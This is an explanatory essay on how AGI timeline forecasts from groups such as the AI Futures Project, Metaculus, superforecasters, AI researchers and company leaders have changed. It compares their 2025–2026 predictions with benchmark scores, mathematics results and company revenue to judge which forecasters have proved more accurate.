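Todd notes that Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 forecast did. The best guide to the later period is Eli Lifland, one of the team's leaders, who now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. That group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland's dates since then are his own, not Samotsvety's, but they show how much a well-informed forecaster's dates can change within a year.

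The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast later. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Several newspapers exaggerated the change. According to the Longterm Wiki, they compared the group's old modal date (the single likeliest year) with its new median, and the median is usually later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail.

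The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates earlier instead. It forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Lifland's median date moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from new data. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and Lifland cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Part of the change was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

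In November 2026 the dates moved again, by more than before. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%, so they concluded that the model had been wrong.

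All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, though still short of AGI, so Lifland's forecast has moved earlier by at least two and a half years since April. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

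### What a shorter forecast is worth

The forecasting groups don't work separately, so even if they all moved earlier, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if each had studied the question alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people rethinking their dates in response to the METR report, among them the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The 10 November post on the Metaculus page is the AI Futures Project's update. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had given a little weight to AI company researchers who kept insisting that automated research was close. Forecasters who seem to be converging may therefore be reading the same report, or each other. They may still be right to revise their dates if the evidence is good, but a reader should count that evidence only once.

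The trend toward shorter forecasts also doesn't show that AGI must arrive earlier than anyone now predicts. A forecaster who expects her own forecast to shorten should already have changed it. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 but expects that next year she will, on average, say 30%. Then she has reason to say 30% today. If 20% is her honest estimate, the changes she expects must average out to zero, for example with an even chance of moving to 35% or to 5%.

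This rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date between six and seven years away. Each year without AGI pushes her date back by a year, even though she has made no mistake, so a receding date doesn't prove hype. By the same reasoning, the Metaculus forecasters needed encouraging news to end up at April 2030 again, because without it their date would have slipped to early 2032.

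Some groups may, however, habitually react too slowly. The researchers' forecasts barely moved for six years and then shortened sharply, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that most forecasters also underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. This is some reason to expect the slower groups' forecasts to shorten further, but it is not a safe assumption for every group. Anyone who had extrapolated the Metaculus trend in February 2025 would have been wrong for the whole of the next year.

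## Which forecasters deserve trust, judged by what has happened since?

People who follow AI closely have the better record since March 2025, at least for forecasts of a year or two. Superforecasters and academic researchers mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected faster progress than occurred, but were probably off by less. It is harder to tell who will be right about AGI, because people who disagree about when it will arrive have predicted near-term progress about equally well.

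Todd had little of this record when he wrote the review, so he judged the groups largely by what they knew and what might bias them. His table on the 80,000 Hours page gives these reasons:

| Group | Reasons for trust | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | See the next systems first; most right about recent progress | Drawn from AI optimists; gain from hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
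| AI researchers | Understand the technology; less selection for optimism | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Metaculus | Good at short-range forecasts; interested in AI | Selection for that interest; skill may not carry over to AGI |
| XPT superforecasters | Good at short-range forecasts | Know less about AI; answered before the 2023 boom; some forecasts already wrong; skill may not carry over |
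| Samotsvety | Extremely good record; know more about AI | Stronger selection for thinking AI important; skill may not carry over |

Later results give some idea of whether interest in AI brought these groups more knowledge or more bias.

### Superforecasters and specialists

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) reports how the superforecasters and the tournament's experts did.

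Four of the questions concerned AI tests. MATH consists of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

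| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to a single event that the experts thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

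Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The questions on climate technology suggest why the experts were more accurate on AI but not overall. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly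 reflect enthusiasm for their own subjects as well as knowledge.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result still gives some support to Todd's preference for reasoning from trends, though less on AGI, because there is no agreed scale for drawing a trend line.

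### Researchers and the mathematics forecasts

Todd's main example against the AI researchers is a modest one, their forecasts of when AI would be able to write simple Python code. In 2022 they expected this around 2027, and in 2023 they moved the date to 2025. Todd thinks AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024, so even the revised forecast was too late.

Researchers had done better before that. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 people who answered the 2016 survey placed six milestones too early and six too late. Only the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had still not mastered, fell outside their 90% range. Those forecasts were well calibrated, so it is hard to dismiss researchers as bad forecasters in general. They seem to have gone wrong when progress in language models sped up.

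Their largest known error is in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

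Other groups missed it too, though their questions differed:

- In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.
- On a copy of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) from June 2026, three months before that result, the median date was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can add years.
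- Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering hard problems with known solutions and finding new ideas.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence for trusting executives, since so many of them make public predictions. But Todd's own error is useful evidence, because he was more bullish than most forecasters, had studied the subject for years, and still gave the event odds of about 13 to 1 against.

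### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Many of the figures come from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
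|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

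FrontierMath measures the share of mathematics problems AI solves, and LiveCodeBench Pro does the same for competitive programming. METR's 80% time horizon is how many hours a software task can take a human expert for AI to still complete it 80% of the time. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within the ranges he gave and two as much too slow. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. He blames his slow forecasts partly on misreading test scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on a steady trend it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. This reasoning works only for low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double.

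The METR forecasts fit his ranking poorly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected a horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 and the public 3. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. All three groups probably underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters did no worse than the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The late AGI date in the review's table came from superforecasters in 2022, and in a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* Todd cited when the forecast was made as one reason for giving it little weight. There is strong evidence against that forecast, but it is not a good reason to ignore superforecasters today.

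Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and scored himself. He is candid about his errors, but admitting that he underestimated AI does not weaken his argument that almost everyone did.

A larger problem is that most of these results reflect one development. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so cautious forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all failed for the same reason. If it had faded, the cautious groups would have been more accurate on those questions, as the superforecasters were on green hydrogen.

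### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This is hard to apply to AGI. If it means a delay of up to a year, their January 2025 forecast of "two to five years" becomes 2027 to 2031. If it means that things take up to three times as long as the leaders say, the range extends to 2040, which is no longer an especially early forecast.

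Their dated claims have done worse than "slightly too optimistic" suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades prominent predictions, and by August 2026 it had settled five of them and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.
- Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
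- Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five predictions is a small sample, and the site picks "the loudest" ones, which probably include more than their share of failures. A verdict of "missed" also doesn't distinguish a claim that came true six months late from one that was far off. Altman's claim is vague enough to argue about. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes a figure showing that Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so some agents were clearly being used for work.

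Both of Todd's original judgements about the company leaders hold up fairly well. They foresaw fast progress when most experts did not, which fits his point that they can see what systems are coming. Their dates were too early, as he had warned. Their forecasts are a useful sign of what the companies are about to build, but the dates are not reliable enough to plan around. Their boldest claim, Amodei's prediction of AI better than almost all humans at almost everything, has until the end of 2027 and is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts it with the LEAP experts' slower forecasts.

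### People drawn to AI

Nobody can yet score the AGI dates from Metaculus and Samotsvety, but similar people have made many shorter-term forecasts. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict that year's AI progress, and 421 people replied. They were mostly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If interest in AI made people badly overestimate its progress, the error should have been obvious in this group.

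For the most part it wasn't. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
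| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They were too optimistic about only one of the six. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd, answering later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026. They did worst on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in the year, but it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the result.

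*AI 2027*, the scenario that Samotsvety's Eli Lifland helped to write, was bolder and has also done fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging every prediction separately instead gives 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. At 80% of the predicted pace, a development the scenario placed 20 months away would take 25 months.

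The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best model reached 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors graded it themselves, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can check the grading. They had presented the scenario as the most likely single path, but their median dates were later.

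In November, Lifland and colleagues went further and estimated that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate is rough, because METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times its historical rate.

Even the best forecasters in this group have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She also warned that the new estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test.

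Selection bias toward people interested in AI therefore seems to be a smaller problem than Todd feared in 2025, at least for forecasts of test scores. This is some reason to give Metaculus and Samotsvety more weight than the 2022 superforecasters.

### From test scores to AGI

People who forecast AI benchmark scores well may not be any better at forecasting AGI. Epoch AI split the AI Digest respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Since 90% of all respondents expected it by 2040, the comparison does not show how well real sceptics forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no clear relation between XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks.

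One explanation is that people disagree about what the tests measure. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, could predict the same benchmark scores for next year, but Erdil would consider those scores less relevant to AGI. If so, comparing their benchmark forecasts cannot show which of them is right about when AGI will arrive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Nearly all the benchmarks above use verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked by a computer or against a marking scheme. A mathematical proof is verifiable too, even when the problem is new. Much professional work isn't, because people may disagree about what counts as a good result.

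Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measures a similar gap using data from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied lengths more than 110 times those observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a little under two years at the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland used in spring 2026. AI's performance on real work might therefore follow its performance on the tests after a delay. However, Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would mean the delay is growing.

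The economic evidence is mixed. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But this was easy to predict, since large effects are rare in any 18-month period, and the result is consistent with AGI arriving early or late. Revenue is a harder test because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores, and even the enthusiasts forecast too little of it. However, companies can earn a lot from AI that does many short, checkable tasks well, so fast-growing revenue does not show that AI can do long, open-ended ones.
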